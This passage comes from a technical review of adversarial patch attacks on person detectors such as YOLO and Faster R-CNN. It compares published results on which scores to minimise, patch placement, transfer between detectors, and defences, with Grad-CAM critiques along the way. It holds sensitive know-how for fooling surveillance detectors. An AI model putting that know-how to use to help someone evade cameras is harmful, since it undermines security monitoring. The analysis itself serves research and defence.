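A one-pixel shift changes how the patch lines up with the network's sampling, without changing the patch itself or meaningfully changing its surroundings. YOLOv3 halves the resolution several times on the way to its coarsest grid, and each halving keeps values only at every second position, so after the shift different pixels fall on those positions. The fixed patch probably exploited one exact alignment. If so, moving it by 32 pixels, the spacing of the coarsest grid, should restore much of the effect, because the alignment would be the same again. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not test this.

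Patches trained at random positions reached 72.1%, and 73.5% when the position also varied within each training batch. Their patterns were also more elaborate. The same network and loss can thus produce two patches that probably work in different ways, so an explanation that holds for one patch needs testing again on the next.

Schack and colleagues tested patches at different angles to the camera. Their first patch, the Lee and Kolter type trained against YOLOv3, still worked when turned to the side or tilted up or down by up to about 40 degrees. When they rotated it in its own plane, it lost its effect beyond 20 degrees, although its training had included rotation.

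They tested a second patch, trained against YOLOv5, by placing it over single objects. On a picture of a person, it lowered the detector's confidence from 0.70 to 0.19, but when the patch was turned 30 degrees in either direction, the confidence rose again to about 0.5. A bottle, detected with a confidence of 0.67 without the patch, stayed undetected even when the patch was turned. If the detector were responding to the patch alone, turning it should weaken the attack equally in both cases. The result suggests that the object underneath also matters, unless the patch covered so much of the bottle that its angle was irrelevant.

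Distance matters for a similar reason. Cheng and colleagues attached printed posters to the fronts of T-shirts and filmed three people wearing them. They counted a frame as a success if the detector missed the person or badly misplaced the box. The 2019 pattern succeeded in 12% of frames at 1.5 metres, 59% at 3 metres and none at 4.5 metres. As the person walks away, the poster still covers the same share of the body, but its blotches take up fewer pixels. The attack seems to need blotches within a certain range of pixel sizes. The camera also loses detail at 4.5 metres, which may be enough to explain the failure there, since Schack and colleagues found that a heavily blurred patch had no effect on their detector.

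### Coloured light

The printed patch of Schack and colleagues was much weaker under a coloured lamp than a digital change of hue had suggested. The digital change may have been a poor imitation of the lamp, and they tried to improve it by training a small network to choose the settings that best reproduced a photograph taken under the lamp. To imitate a single coloured light, the network had to change hue, brightness, contrast and saturation together, and the match was still imperfect. With only 28 photographs to work from, the network may not have found the best settings.

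The two tests also differed in which colours weakened the attack. Under the real lamp, the patch failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. In the digital version, the patch was disturbed only slightly, between 150 and 200 degrees. A lamp changes how each ink and surface in the room reflects light, whereas a digital hue shift rotates all colours by the same amount. The patch evidently relies partly on colour, but a digital test can give misleading results about which colours weaken it.

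### Patches that move between detectors

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, trained patches against several detectors and tested every patch on every detector. Their loss acts on all candidate boxes at once. For raw scores $S_i$, where a positive value means "present", it is

$$L_{obj}=\mathbb{E}\sum_i \max(S_i+1,\,0)^2$$

Three boxes with scores of 2, 0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25 and 0 to the loss. The optimiser therefore acts on the first two scores together, most strongly on the higher one, and boxes that the detector would drop anyway have no effect. The 2019 loss depends only on the highest score.

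The table gives average precision for people in COCO photographs. Here the reference boxes come from human annotators, so the first row shows each detector's accuracy without a patch. C4 and FPN are two versions of Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector. C4 proposes regions using features at a single scale, while FPN uses features at several scales.

| Patch on the person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, C4 | Faster R-CNN, FPN |
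|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey | 48.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Detail of a Seurat painting | 43.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 51.6% |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 10.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 28.3% | 31.5% |
| Trained on C4 | 37.9% | 57.6% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| Trained on FPN | 22.6% | 40.2% | 20.9% | 23.5% |

The patch trained on YOLOv2 hides people from both versions of Faster R-CNN slightly better than the patches trained on those detectors. This contrasts with the weak transfer that Thys and colleagues reported for their own patches, and it means the two-stage design does not protect against a patch trained on a single-stage detector.

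Wu and colleagues add that patches made for Faster R-CNN are not very effective against YOLO. This is true of the C4 patch, which is only 10 points more effective than plain grey on YOLOv2 and 8 on YOLOv3, but the FPN patch is about 25 points more effective than grey on each. In the other direction, the YOLOv2 patch is 28.5 points more effective than grey on FPN, and the YOLOv3 patch is 18.5 points more effective. After using the grey patch to account for occlusion, the difference between the two directions is mostly specific to C4.

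They also retrained the detectors from scratch, which gives the same architecture with different weights. The patch trained on the original YOLOv2 was even stronger against the retrained one, lowering average precision to 7.5%. For YOLOv3 the effect weakened, and average precision rose from 17.8% to 36.1%. So at least for YOLOv2, the pattern exploits something that training produces reliably.

A detail from Seurat's *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* serves as a control because, like the YOLOv2 patch, it looks to people like a crowd with umbrellas. If the patch worked through its visible content, the painting should work too, but it does little better than grey on YOLOv2 and slightly worse than grey on Faster R-CNN. The network therefore responds to something in the trained patch that people can't find by looking for figures.

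Wu and colleagues also put a patch trained on people onto objects of all 20 PASCAL VOC classes, and it lowered average precision more than plain grey did in every class. For cows, average precision fell to 2.4%, against 28.6% with grey, and for buses to 13.5%, against 26.9%. A patch trained on horses lowered average precision for people to 16.0%, against 35.8% with grey, but it was less effective than grey on horses. If these patches suppress features, many of those features would have to be ones that people share with cows and buses, such as cues that some solid object is present.

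Wu and colleagues also published maps of YOLOv2's scores for people with and without a patch, which the 2019 paper lacks. They write that "the corresponding pixels in the feature maps are suppressed". However, each pixel in these maps is an objectness score, which is the quantity their loss lowers. The maps therefore show only where the optimisation worked, and are not evidence for feature suppression.

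### Why the best target differs between architectures

In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack should lower a detector's objectness score, its class scores or both, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They trained one patch to lower the highest objectness score, one to lower the highest class score, and one to lower the product of the two. The objects were packets of snacks and pieces of fruit, which vary far less than people do.

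Objectness was an effective target on YOLOv5, and the class score on Faster R-CNN. The way each detector assembles its final score goes some way towards explaining this. YOLOv5 multiplies the two scores, as YOLOv2 does, so any cut in objectness lowers the result in proportion. In Faster R-CNN the first stage uses objectness only to rank candidate regions and pass the best ones on. The second stage then scores each of these regions for every class, including one called "background", and the final score comes from there. If a region's objectness falls from 0.9 to 0.5 but the region still ranks high enough to pass, the attack has achieved nothing. Lowering the class scores does hide the object, because the lost probability can go to "background". (Xu and colleagues took this route too: against Faster R-CNN, they trained their shirt to push every box towards "background".)

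Na and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it, for instance by counting how many regions still pass the first stage. Their argument that lowering YOLOv5's class score may not be enough when objectness is high is also incomplete. The two scores are multiplied, so a class score near zero would hide the object at any objectness. A more likely reason is that the snack detector has 21 class scores per box, all of which must stay low, but only one objectness score.

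Minimizing the product of objectness and class score worked best on both detectors. In the 2019 experiments it worked less well than minimizing objectness alone, so the earlier ranking does not carry over. The difference may come from how the networks compute class scores. YOLOv2's class scores add up to a fixed total, whereas YOLOv5 computes each one separately, so all of them can fall together.

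The controls in this study show that a trained patch's advantage over random noise depends heavily on the detector. On the snack images, a patch of random noise lowered YOLOv5's mAP from 99.6% to 65.9%, and a trained patch lowered it to 7.9%. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 45.6% with noise and 36.7% with a trained patch. Most of the damage to Faster R-CNN therefore came from covering part of the object, and comparing the trained patch only with clean images would have made the attack look far stronger than it was.

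### Detectors without an objectness score

Recent YOLO versions have dropped the objectness score. For each box and class the network computes one raw value $z$, and the final score is

$$s_{\text{person}}=\sigma(z_{\text{person}})$$

This value has to be low both when the box is empty and when it contains a dog. An attacker can no longer choose between two factors. The class scores also do not have to add up to a fixed total, so lowering "person" does not raise "teddy bear". A pattern that relabels a person has to raise the other class's score separately.

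*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes an attack on such a network, YOLOv10b. The patterns look like military splinter camouflage. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest seed point, and the optimiser can move the points but not change the colours. Since there is no objectness score to minimise, the loss uses the highest raw class score in the image from each of the network's two output branches. One branch proposes many boxes per object and normally runs only during training. The other proposes a single box per object, so YOLOv10 needs no non-maximum suppression.

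Researchers cannot draw an objectness map for such a detector. They can map the "person" scores, but a dark area could mean either that the detector detects nothing there or that it assigns the object to another class. To distinguish these cases, they also need a map of the highest score across all classes. The Voronoi study includes neither map and leaves the pattern's effect on the network's activations to future work.

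Its controls are good, though, because every trained pattern has a counterpart with the same colours and kind of shapes but random seed points. Pasted as a patch inside the person's box in COCO photographs, the trained patterns were only slightly more effective than these counterparts, with average precision of 39% to 42% for the trained patterns and 45% for the counterparts. When the pattern covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, average precision was 26% to 29% with the trained patterns and 59% to 70% with the counterparts. These figures are averaged over box-overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so part of the drop may come from poorly placed boxes rather than missed people.

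The difference may be due to area, since clothing covers much more of a person than a patch does. The patterns trained on clothing support this explanation, because they also did little when pasted into COCO photographs as patches. But those photographs differ from the rendered people in many other ways.

Swapping the colour palette while keeping every shape in place removed nearly all of the effect. The random counterparts had already shown that the colours alone are not enough. The network must therefore be responding to particular colours in particular arrangements, which is consistent with coloured lamps interfering with Schack and colleagues' patch.

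The study also cut the rendered people out and pasted them onto unrelated backgrounds. Average precision with the random patterns was now 86% to 89%, probably because the cut-out edges made people easier to find. The trained patterns still lowered it to between 38% and 51%. An attack that depended on particular scenery should have become weaker, so this result counts against a strong role for the background, though the context account could still apply to patches outside the person's box.

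The patterns also worked without retraining on other models in the YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 families, with an average drop of about 37 points. The drop ranged from 18 points for YOLOv9e to 51 for YOLOv10s. These tests were all digital, and no garments were printed for the study.

### Which findings depend on YOLOv2

In April 2026, Yan and colleagues published results for eight detectors, old and new. Their loss starts from the final confidence for "person", so it works on detectors with or without an objectness score. The table shows each detector's mAP on INRIA when the patch was trained on the detector it attacks.

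| Detector | Separate objectness score | mAP with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Yes | 0.89% |
| YOLOv3 | Yes | 11.98% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Yes | 2.15% |
| YOLOv4 | Yes | 18.87% |
| YOLOv5 | Yes | 6.19% |
| YOLOv8 | No | 7.42% |
| YOLOv9 | No | 6.95% |
| Faster R-CNN | First stage only | 28.40% |

YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 are about as vulnerable as YOLOv5, so removing the objectness score did not protect them. Some of each drop in detection performance must come from the patch covering part of the person, but the comparison has no noise or grey patch as a control to measure how much. Na and colleagues' results suggest that this share could be large for Faster R-CNN.

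How well these patches transfer is harder to determine because the paper's table and text label the axes differently. According to the table's headings, a patch trained on YOLOv2 brings every other detector down to about 1% or less. According to the text, the axes are reversed, so YOLOv2 falls to about 1% or less whichever detector the patch was trained on. The text is more plausible, because under the table's headings the YOLOv2 patch would work better against YOLOv4 (0.08%) than against YOLOv2 itself. The text also agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose patch trained on Faster R-CNN worked well on YOLOv2. If the text is right, YOLOv2 is unusually easy to attack, and the 2019 board succeeded partly because it was used against YOLOv2.

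The basic effect is not limited to YOLOv2. A worn pattern can lower the scores of single-stage and two-stage detectors, with or without an objectness score, by more than a grey, noisy or randomly arranged pattern does. Studies agree less on which score the attack should minimise. Thys and colleagues found objectness the most effective target, and Na and colleagues report that a study of aerial images found the same. In Na and colleagues' own tests, however, minimising the product of objectness and class score worked better on both detectors.

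Thys and colleagues remarked that the teddy bear seemed to overpower the person. This explanation is tied more closely to YOLOv2 because it relies on class probabilities that add up to a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others. In YOLOv5 and later versions, the class scores do not compete in this way. Patches also hide people from these detectors. If they do so by attention capture, the patch and the person must compete somewhere in the layers before the output.

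## Patches that hide people without touching them

A patch on someone's chest covers part of the body and also adds a pattern inside the person's box, so the two effects are hard to separate. A patch in the corner of the picture doesn't change any of the person's pixels, so if it makes the detector miss the person, it must be acting from outside the box, as the context account describes. In 2019 Lee and Kolter built such a patch against YOLOv3, and Saha and colleagues built others against YOLOv2.

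### One patch for a whole scene

Lee and Kolter wanted a single sign that would make the detector miss everything in view. They did not write a special loss for hiding. They took the loss $J$ that YOLOv3 minimises in its own training, which measures how far its boxes and labels are from the correct ones, and looked for the patch $\delta$ that makes it as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,t}\big[J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big]$$

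Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct boxes and labels, and $h_\theta$ the detector with fixed weights $\theta$. The function $A$ pastes the patch into the photograph after a random change $t$ to the patch's position, size, angle and brightness.

This objective rewards any mistake, so a patch could raise the loss by causing false detections or by hiding real objects. Lee and Kolter argue that it favours hiding, because every grid cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss, and the loss grows most when the detector finds none of these objects. *DPatch* instead lowered the loss for a false answer in which the patch is the object to detect. Its pixel values could also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which screens and printers cannot reproduce. The table shows mAP on COCO with both patches restricted to that range.

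| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

People were the most resistant class at the threshold of 0.5, with an average precision of 23.06%.

Part of each drop occurs because the patch sometimes covered an object, since it was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image and was placed at random. The table doesn't include a plain patch, but Lee and Kolter remark that DPatch did only marginally better than a random image, so the DPatch column roughly shows the effect of covering alone. By that estimate, the pattern itself accounts for about 26 points of the drop at the lowest threshold.

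False detections may account for some of the rest. The optimised pattern contains zebra stripes, and zebras had the lowest average precision of any class at the threshold of 0.001, at 1.27%. If the detector reported a zebra on the patch in many images, this alone would greatly lower the average precision for zebras, even if the detector still found the real ones. Lee and Kolter describe no correction for this.

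They also write that the patch attracts most of the candidate boxes in their confidence plot. In YOLOv3, however, the boxes around a pedestrian far from the patch stay in their own cells and only lose confidence, so this is not attention capture in the sense of the patch pulling boxes towards itself. The plot would look the same if the patch lowered the distant scores through a separate mechanism and also happened to resemble an object.

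The comparison with DPatch is better evidence about capture because, according to Lee and Kolter, the detector often reported DPatch with high confidence and still detected the other objects. A strong response at the patch is therefore not enough to hide anything else.

For a physical test, they printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam running YOLOv3. It suppressed objects it did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. Its effect weakened with distance, so a patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it failed on those the detector was confident enough about. The researchers give no success rate. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, similarly concluded from earlier patches against detectors for aerial photographs that patches work better when they are larger and closer to their targets. They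 therefore surrounded aircraft with a pattern instead of painting the aircraft.

### Blindness to one class

Saha and colleagues had the narrower aim of making YOLOv2 miss one chosen class. Their patch measures 100 × 100 pixels and sits in the top left corner of a 416 × 416 image, covering just under 6% of the area. For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, they kept only the photographs in which no object of that class overlaps the patch. For people, this left 1,286 of 2,097 photographs.

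Their main loss lowers the class score at the cells that contain the chosen objects and does not include objectness. They first made a separate patch for each photograph. As controls, they put something else in the corner where the patch had been.

| Patch in the corner | mAP, all 20 classes | AP, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.04% | 75.62% |
| White | 76.33% | 75.69% |
| Random noise | 76.20% | 75.60% |
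| Out-of-context image content | 75.93% | 75.68% |
| Lowers the class score | 55.42% | 59.87% |
| Lowers objectness | 58.49% | 58.30% |

Covering the corner alone does not reduce the detector's performance, so the 20.6-point drop comes from the pattern. Saha and colleagues also excluded false detections on the patch from the scoring, which rules out the problem with the zebras.

They then trained one universal patch per class on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half. Average performance fell by a similar amount, from 76.85% to 56.24%, but performance on people fell only from 75.41% to 65.2%. A universal patch 75 pixels wide barely reduced performance on people (to 75.09%).

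The universal patch's effect varied greatly by class. Average precision fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes, but only from 77.39% to 77.12% for dining tables. Scenery alone doesn't seem to explain the differences between classes. Aeroplanes usually appear against sky or a runway, while people appear anywhere, but cats also appear in many settings and they lost 36 points.

The last row of the table comes from the supplement, where Saha and colleagues also attacked objectness. They did this because a patch that lowers only the class score may leave the box in place under another label, like the teddy bear in the 2019 experiments. Average precision for people fell by about 17 points, slightly more than with the class-score attack, but they ran this optimisation for longer, so the two rows are not directly comparable. The result shows that a pattern in the corner can lower the detector's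 estimate that there is any object where the person stands.

These figures use a confidence threshold of 0.005, far below the 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used. At 0.005, a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.855 to 0.01 still counts as detected but ranks low. An operator using a higher threshold might therefore miss more people than the drop in average precision suggests.

The attack also worked on street scenes from the KITTI dataset, where a universal patch lowered average precision for pedestrians from 51.7% to 34.2%. Saha and colleagues write that their patches do not affect detection of other classes, but they publish scores for the universal patches only for the attacked class.

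### How the corner reaches a distant box

On YOLOv2's final grid, each layer of 3 × 3 filters can carry information one cell further. The corner patch covers the first four columns and rows, and the pedestrian in the YOLOv2 example is centred in column 6, row 7, counting from zero. That cell is three columns and four rows from the nearest cell of the patch, so four 3 × 3 layers can carry the patch's influence to it. Fewer may be enough, because earlier layers have already spread that influence beyond the patch's borders.

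Saha and colleagues argue that the patch can exploit the detector's "contextual reasoning" because the final units' receptive fields span the whole image. The wide receptive fields explain how the attack is possible, but it is less clear that reasoning about scenes has much to do with it. Out-of-context content in the corner also changes the scene, yet it barely changed the scores. The adversarial pattern may work through the connection between the corner and the box, whether or not the network normally uses that connection to judge what belongs in a scene. The context account holds either way, because it only requires influence from outside the box.

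A patch can add evidence at a distant box as well as remove it. In another experiment, Saha and colleagues optimised patches to give every object in a photograph a chosen wrong label. They tested photographs without people, scoring each object as though "person" were its correct label. Average precision for that label rose from 0 to 28.64%, so the patch must have raised the "person" scores of boxes around other things. A hiding patch in the corner could therefore work by weakening the person's features at a distance, or by leaving them intact and adding evidence against the "person" label.

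### A heat map for a single box

Saha and colleagues tried using Grad-CAM to see how much of the surroundings YOLOv2 uses for one detection, but found it unsuitable. When they applied it to the detection of the right-most boat in a photograph of three boats, the map highlighted all three. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid, so it loses the position of the box.

Their version, DetGrad-CAM, multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and only then adds up the channels:

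$$\tilde G^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose a grid has only two cells, each with a pedestrian, and one channel has the value 5 in both. The score of the left pedestrian's box has a gradient of 0.4 in the left cell and 0 in the right. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.2 and gives both pedestrians a heat of 1.0. DetGrad-CAM gives the left one 2.0 and the right one 0.

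This repair is sensible for a detector, but like Grad-CAM, the new maps give no heat to a region that lowers the person's score. They can show how far outside a box the evidence for it lies, but not which region is hiding the person.

### Training a detector to rely less on its surroundings

If the corner patch needs influence from outside the box, a detector with less of that influence should resist it. Saha and colleagues tested this by adding a term to YOLOv2's training loss. For a detection with score $y^c$ and box $B$, they measured how strongly each cell of an intermediate layer affects the score and converted the results into shares of the total:

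$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad \hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}$$

The extra term rewards the share that falls inside the box:

$$L_{\text{grad}}=-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

If 70% of the gradient lies inside the box, the term is −0.7, and if all of it does, the term reaches its minimum of −1. Since the region's boundary follows the box, larger objects have larger regions.

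They compared this penalty with several alternatives. One was to cut objects out of some training photographs and paste them into others, so that the surroundings would no longer predict the object. Another was the network from the opening section whose later filters cover a single cell. They also tried penalising the gradient at the image's pixels instead of at an intermediate layer, and adversarial training, in which the detector is trained on attacked images. They tested each detector with universal patches made to attack that detector.

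| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85% | 56.24% | 20.61 |
| Gradient penalty at an intermediate layer | 76.09% | 64.84% | 11.25 |
| Pasted out-of-context objects | 65.67% | 60.35% | 5.32 |
| Single-cell filters in later layers | 59.55% | 59.57% | None |
| Gradient penalty at the pixels | 65.80% | 48.97% | 16.83 |
| Adversarial training, shorter attack | 70.47% | 50.47% | 20.00 |
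| Adversarial training, longer attack | 64.01% | 41.55% | 22.46 |

With the penalty at the intermediate layer, the detector had an mAP of 61.31% against patches made for each image, compared with 55.42% without the penalty. This nearly halved the drop in mAP from these patches, but the penalty also lowered mAP on clean images by 0.76 points. The benefit was smaller for detecting people. Against the universal patch, average precision was 67.05% with the penalty and 65.2% without it, and the penalty lowered average precision on clean images by 1.29 points.

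Pasted objects and single-cell filters reduced the drop in score caused by the attack, but clean scores with these methods were so low that the gradient penalty still gave higher scores under attack. The low clean scores fit the idea that detectors benefit from context, but they may have other causes. Small filters reduce the network's capacity, and photographs with pasted objects look less like the test photographs.

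### Less context, or less useful gradients?

To optimize a patch, an attacker follows the gradient of the person's score back to the patch, through the layer where the penalty acts. Training could therefore have left the corner's influence in place and only made it harder to find by following the gradient. Saha and colleagues were right to attack each detector with its own patches, but they don't report testing the defended detector with patches from the ordinary one or with a gradient-free search. If either attack succeeded where the defended detector's own patches failed, it would show that the penalty had only hidden the weakness.

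Another experiment in the same paper supports this worry. Blurring the attacked images raised mAP from 56.24% to 71.53%, but when Saha and colleagues included the blur when optimising the patch, mAP fell to 53.25%. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) warn that stronger attacks adapted to the defence could break most existing defences.

There is also some evidence that less useful gradients don't explain the whole improvement. If they did, the penalty at the pixels should have given the best protection, because it acts directly on the gradient that an attacker follows. But the detector trained with that penalty still lost 16.83 points. This evidence is weak, because it is unknown how much the training reduced the detector's gradients.

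The penalty can also fail because it measures only the share of the gradients that lies inside the box, which a network can raise without reducing the influence of pixels outside. If the gradients add up to 7 inside the box and 3 outside, the share inside is 0.7. Raising the inside total to 27 brings the share to 0.9, but changing the pixels outside still moves the score as much as before. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes, whereas a patch can change its pixels by any amount.

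The defended network almost certainly still relies on the surroundings. The corner patch had no effect when the filters after the sixteenth layer were single-cell, so its influence normally seems to need those later layers to reach the objects. The penalty acts at the same depth. If the defended network works similarly, the 11.25 points it still loses must come from cells outside the box.

Saha and colleagues show DetGrad-CAM maps in which the defended detector appears to use less of the surroundings, but these maps can't settle whether it does. They are built from the same kind of gradient that the training pushed into the box, so they show only that the penalty moved the gradients.

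Gradients can also be a poor guide to what a network relies on. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to count crosses in simple pictures. During training, a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer, but in the validation pictures it switched corners. An ordinary network followed the box and got the answers wrong. Penalizing gradients outside the crosses prevented this, and so did scrambling the pixels outside the crosses during training. With scrambling, the heat maps still marked the box, although the network could not have learned from it. On medical images, Viviano and colleagues found no strong link between better-placed heat maps and better predictions on new data. These networks were not detectors, but the results make it risky to infer from a shift in gradients that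 a network has stopped using an object's surroundings.

Xiang and colleagues built a defence that does not depend on gradients. They blank out one half of the image after another and run an ordinary detector on the rest. A patch in the blanked half can't affect the result, so for some objects they can prove that no patch of a given size and placement would hide the object. The earlier *DetectorGuard* (2021) offered such a guarantee for 28.6% of PASCAL VOC objects when the patch is far from the object, assuming a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. The proof doesn't cover the other objects, but they aren't necessarily easy to hide. The gradient penalty has no comparable guarantee, and its scores hold only for the attacks that Saha and colleagues tried.

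### From the surroundings to the body

There is still strong evidence that patches can act through context. Adversarial patterns in the corner lower a person's scores, ordinary patches in the same place do not, and the effect disappears when the later layers can't mix neighbouring cells. The gradient penalty provides weaker evidence.

*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) later used far more of the surroundings, replacing everything around the objects in COCO photographs with an optimised pattern and leaving the objects untouched. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 66.1% to 36.0%. Random noise in the background lowered it to 57.4%, so the optimised pattern accounts for about 21 of the 30 points lost. The objects still detected were mostly those among other objects, such as a phone in front of people, where the pattern could not surround them closely.

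Lian and colleagues also rendered a person turning through a full circle in front of a plain grey background, and tested the same pattern in different places. YOLOv3 detected the person in 5% of frames when the pattern was behind them and in every frame when it was on them. Faster R-CNN detected the person in every frame in both cases.

The YOLOv3 result shows that a pattern can hide a person when placed behind them but be useless as clothing, so we can infer little about how worn patterns work from success in the background. But on YOLOv5l, a newer network, neither placement hid the person at a threshold of 0.25. At 0.55, the pattern worked slightly better on the body, where the network detected the person in 71.4% of frames, compared with 80.8% when the pattern was in the background. A background pattern also lies partly inside the person's box, because the box is a rectangle and the pattern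 fills the space beside the head and between the legs. It also borders the whole outline of the body, so it may disrupt the edges that the detector uses to recognise a person.

A patch on the chest has a much shorter path to the person's score, and nothing in the optimisation favours a longer one. The 2019 board was weaker when held off centre, which also fits a short path. The corner patches lowered average precision for people by between 10 and 17 points on PASCAL VOC, while the best 2019 patch lowered it by almost 75 on INRIA. Noise on the torso accounted for about 6 of those 75 points. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the datasets, thresholds and scoring differ.

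Saha and colleagues tested their network with single-cell filters only on patches in the corner. Training a worn patch against it, with a noise patch as a control, could provide a more direct test. If the worn patch still hid people, it would not need the later layers to carry its influence from cell to cell. If it failed, the cause could be the lost connections to the surroundings or those between the patch and the rest of the body, and a further test would be needed to separate the two.

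## A hiding patch that Grad-CAM marks as evidence for a person

Liang and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps of the "person" class score for people hidden by Thys and colleagues' objectness patch. They expected the patch to count against that class, which would have given its pixels little or no heat. Instead, its pixels were among the hottest in the image, meaning that Grad-CAM had marked the patch as evidence for a person.

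Liang and colleagues called this heat a signature that a defender might use to recognise an attack. It is also awkward for anyone who reads heat maps as explanations.

### One box, two scores

The result is much less surprising given that the attack lowered objectness, while the Grad-CAM map was computed for the class score. Suppose a pedestrian's best box has an objectness score of 0.9 and a class score of 0.8, giving a product of 0.72. After the attack, objectness is 0.2 and the class score has risen to 0.95. The product is now 0.19, so the detector misses the pedestrian at a threshold of 0.4. A map of the class score can still highlight the patch, because that score is higher than before.

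A single change inside the network can move the two scores in opposite directions. YOLOv2 computes both from the same feature values but weights them differently for each. In a toy version with two channels, $A_1$ responds to bodies and $A_2$ to some texture in the patch:

$$t_o=A_1-1.2\,A_2,\qquad z=A_1+0.5\,A_2-2.5$$

The objectness score is $\sigma(t_o)$, and $\sigma(z)$ is the probability of "person" against all other classes combined. Suppose that without the patch, $A_1=3.4$ and $A_2=1$. Then $t_o=2.2$ and $z=1.4$, so the scores are 0.90 and 0.80. If the patch raises $A_2$ to 4 and leaves the body channel unchanged, then $t_o=-1.4$ and $z=2.9$, and the scores become 0.20 and 0.95, as in the example above. The heat for "person" in this cell also rises, because it is proportional to $A_1+0.5A_2$, which goes from 3.9 to 5.4.

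In this version the patch works by attention capture, since the body channel does not change. But feature suppression could leave the class map just as hot. If a third channel responded to the outline of a body and counted towards objectness but not towards the class, a patch that suppressed it would lower objectness without changing the "person" map. So the heat that Liang and colleagues found does not favour either account.

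Heat for "person" on the patch fits better with hiding than with relabelling. A patch that turned the person into a teddy bear would have to lower the probability of "person", so heat for "person" on its surface would be odd. But Grad-CAM maps are a poor guide to how high a score is. The cat, for example, stayed highlighted when its probability was near zero. The two scores for the missed person's best box would show directly whether the patch hid the person or relabelled them.

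It is also unclear which box the heat belongs to, because ordinary Grad-CAM does not separate detections of the same class, as Saha and colleagues showed with boats. With several pedestrians in the photograph, heat on the patch could partly reflect the detection of another pedestrian.

### Evidence that the map leaves out

Drawing the map for objectness, the score that the attack lowers, would not solve this problem in the toy network, because the patch would not show up. The weighted sum at the patch is $3.4-4.8=-1.4$, which the ReLU turns into zero heat.

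Liang and colleagues used a version of Grad-CAM that includes this ReLU, so even if their expectation had been right, they could not have confirmed it from the map.

Suppression over the rest of the body is hard to see for a different reason. If the patch weakens the features of the head and legs, the heat there should fall. But people usually rescale each map so that its hottest point is bright red, so heat of 4 on the head and 2 on the legs looks the same as heat of 2 and 1. A general weakening would be visible only if the maps for the attacked and unattacked images shared a scale, and the unattacked image should show the person with an ordinary board.

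Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradients, so that the map highlights whatever lowers the score. Applied to objectness in the toy network, it would give the patch a heat of 1.4. Keeping the positive and negative parts separate would be even more informative. Without the patch they are 3.4 and −1.2. Capture changes them to 3.4 and −4.8, whereas suppression would shrink the positive part. A patch might do some of both.

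### Gradients on the patch and elsewhere

Liang and colleagues examined how a patch could lower objectness and still have a high Grad-CAM score. For each pixel, they compared two gradients, which measure how a small change in the pixel would affect objectness and the Grad-CAM score. The gradients pointed in opposite directions for 50.3% of the patch's pixels but only 7.93% of ordinary pixels.

Nudging each of 1,000 ordinary pixels slightly in the direction that lowers objectness also lowers the Grad-CAM score for about 921 of them and raises it for 79. If every nudge has an equal effect, the Grad-CAM score drops sharply along with objectness. For 1,000 patch pixels, about 497 nudges lower the score and 503 raise it, so they cancel almost exactly. An optimiser can therefore lower objectness without lowering the Grad-CAM score, so the attack doesn't have to make the patch look cold on the Grad-CAM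 heatmap.

The two gradients have opposite signs at 50.3% of the patch's pixels, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their signs are therefore unrelated on the patch, since a systematic conflict would give a share well above half. This can explain why the heat on the patch did not fall, but not why it ended up among the highest in the image. The gradients might be much larger at the pixels where they disagree, in which case lowering objectness would raise the heat. A count of signs can't show this because it ignores the size of the gradients.

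The share near 50% may also reflect when the gradients were measured. Training stops when small changes to the patch no longer lower objectness by much, and by then the remaining gradients are small and their signs fairly arbitrary. If the gradients come from finished patches, as seems likely, we would expect a share near 50% whatever the patch does to the network. Measuring the share at intervals during training would help test this. If the two gradients already disagree early on, while objectness is still falling quickly, the disagreement comes from the attack itself rather than from the end of training.

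### The "person in person" hypothesis

Liang and colleagues guess that Grad-CAM marks the patch as evidence for a person because the patch acts as a second person inside the outline of the real one. They call this "person in person", and they did not test it.

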